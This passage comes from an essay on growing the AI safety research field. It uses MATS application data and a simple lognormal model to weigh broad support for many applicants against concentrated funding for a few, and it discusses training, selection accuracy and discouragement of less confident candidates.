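The commenter who doubted the quality of MATS participants disagreed, arguing that people who don't get in will push for lower standards and learn to imitate whatever selectors look for, which makes evaluation harder for everyone. Kidd had not noticed much of this pressure at MATS. A participant who used to recruit at AI safety workshops described another danger. The clearest success there was a person who arrived with little interest in AI safety, left convinced, and a few months later took a job at OpenAI making AI more capable. One case is little evidence of how often this happens,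 but it is a reason to measure what recruits do as well as how many there are.

The belief that researchers differ greatly in ability can lead to targeted outreach instead of mass recruitment. An AI safety researcher who joined the field between 2015 and 2020 wrote on a forum that they had come to accept that impact is heavy-tailed and that successful people are often good, not just lucky. The researcher therefore lost interest in recruiting large numbers of people in the hope that something good would result, and now tries to reach only the very best. In their experience, the best thinkers in the field are still disproportionately those who joined early. Another participant agreed and added that none of the people they most respected had needed outreach to join.

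This is first-hand evidence that the best people enter the field first, but the sample is biased. People who founded a field are good at thinking in its terms, and newcomers with different ideas may look less insightful to those who share the founders' assumptions. According to one reply, about a dozen people who attended the same college between 2017 and 2020 now work full time on AI safety, far more than from other colleges at that university. Friends seem to have recruited each other, so who joined may have depended partly on luck rather than ability. The researcher also admitted needing a lot of social encouragement before joining, so strict targeting might have missed at least one person worth recruiting.

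A third approach is to give proven researchers more assistants and computing power, as the reader of the growth proposal suggested. This avoids having to judge beginners, but it is limited by how many people one researcher can direct and how much additional computing power helps.

Better training would instead raise the productivity of everyone the field already attracts. The growth-target calculation allows a comparison with faster hiring. Under best-first entry with α = 2, making everyone 37 per cent more productive for five years, while the field grows at its present rate, would achieve as much as raising growth to 50 per cent a year. Under proportional entry, productivity would have to double to have the same effect. So if newcomers are much weaker than existing researchers, a modest improvement in training, management or AI tools can achieve as much as a very large increase in hiring.

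The employers that MATS interviewed wanted fellows to practise on large shared codebases, learn how to choose and limit research projects, and leave with a structured evaluation from a mentor whose standards other organisations know. They also thought that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. Training more supervisors would also let organisations hire more juniors.

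### How much depends on selection

In 2026 about 2,200 people applied to one MATS cohort, roughly 600 reached the final stage and about 120 received offers. Suppose, for illustration, that a funder can either support all 600 finalists or give the top 120 five times as much each. Suppose also that productivity is lognormal with σ = 0.63, which corresponds to attributing 40 per cent of the measured variance to the person.

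Let ρ be the correlation between the selectors' scores and the logarithm of productivity. Let z be the cutoff, in standard deviations above the mean score. The applicants above the cutoff then have the following share of the whole pool's productivity:

share = Φ(ρσ − z),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the top 120 applicants z is 1.60, and for the top 600 it is 0.60.

| Correlation ρ | Average of the 120, relative to all applicants | Average of the 600, relative to all applicants | Total output of the 600, relative to the 120 |
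|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

The figures in the right-hand column assume equal support for everyone. They are also break-even points, because concentrating on the 120 is justified only if five times as much support multiplies a researcher's output by at least that figure. If it makes them 3.6 times as productive, the funder should concentrate on the 120 when ρ is 0.75 but support all 600 when ρ is 0.5.

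MATS found that information from applications explains at most about a quarter of the variance in mentors' ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The figure is approximate, since MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* (2026) reports 8, 34 and 26 per cent in three cohorts. Only admitted fellows have ratings, and their applications were all strong, so the correlation in the whole applicant pool is probably higher. But applications may predict lifetime research output less well than they predict a mentor's impression after a few months.

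At a correlation of 0.5, support has to raise output almost fourfold to break even. The studies of research grants give little reason to expect money alone to have such a large effect. The case for concentration is stronger for researchers with a long record, because twenty papers reveal far more than an application does, but even then the break-even factor is about 3.2. Even a funder who is sure who the best people are needs to check that they can use the extra resources.

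Broad support looks even better if only the single best result matters. With a correlation of 0.5, the most able of the 2,200 applicants would be among the top 120 slightly more than half the time, and among the top 600 about nine times in ten. But this calculation leaves out supervision. If the field can properly supervise only 120 people, supporting 600 is not a real option, and the best use of money may be to create more supervisors.

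A reasonable plan would offer introductory courses and small grants to many people, because these are cheap and selectors know little about the applicants. It would later give large budgets and teams to researchers whose past work provides much better evidence of what they can do.

### People who doubt their rank

Talk of heavy tails can discourage people who would have been useful. One forum writer objected that nobody has a model of ability precise enough to justify claims that only geniuses can do alignment research. If anyone could recognise great researchers at a glance, training programmes could close and a short questionnaire could replace their applications. A commenter added that the saying that 20 per cent of researchers create 80 per cent of the value makes people assume they are probably in the other 80 per cent, and makes them judge others too harshly after a single mistake.

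The saying exaggerates how little most people contribute. If it were true, the average person outside the top fifth would produce a quarter of the field's average. With the same σ of 0.63 as above, the top fifth produce 42 per cent of the output, and the average person outside it produces 73 per cent of the field's average, which is still a substantial contribution.

Discouragement also selects for confidence rather than ability. If the two are unrelated, a warning that drives away the less confident half of applicants halves the pool without raising its average quality. The warning may even lower that average if careful people are more likely to doubt themselves.

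Rejection by a programme is better evidence about a person's ability than a general warning, but it is still weak. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026), 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants had applied before. They did better overall than first-time applicants, mainly because more of them passed the early stages. They may have improved, or perhaps only the stronger candidates tried again. Either way, one rejection doesn't show that someone lacks the ability.

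Not everyone should keep applying indefinitely. Applications take time, and candidates deserve honest feedback early enough to make other plans. Some may contribute more by managing research, running an organisation or working on policy, where the field also struggles to hire. But advice to change paths should rest on what a particular person has done, because the shape of the productivity distribution doesn't show where that person falls in it.
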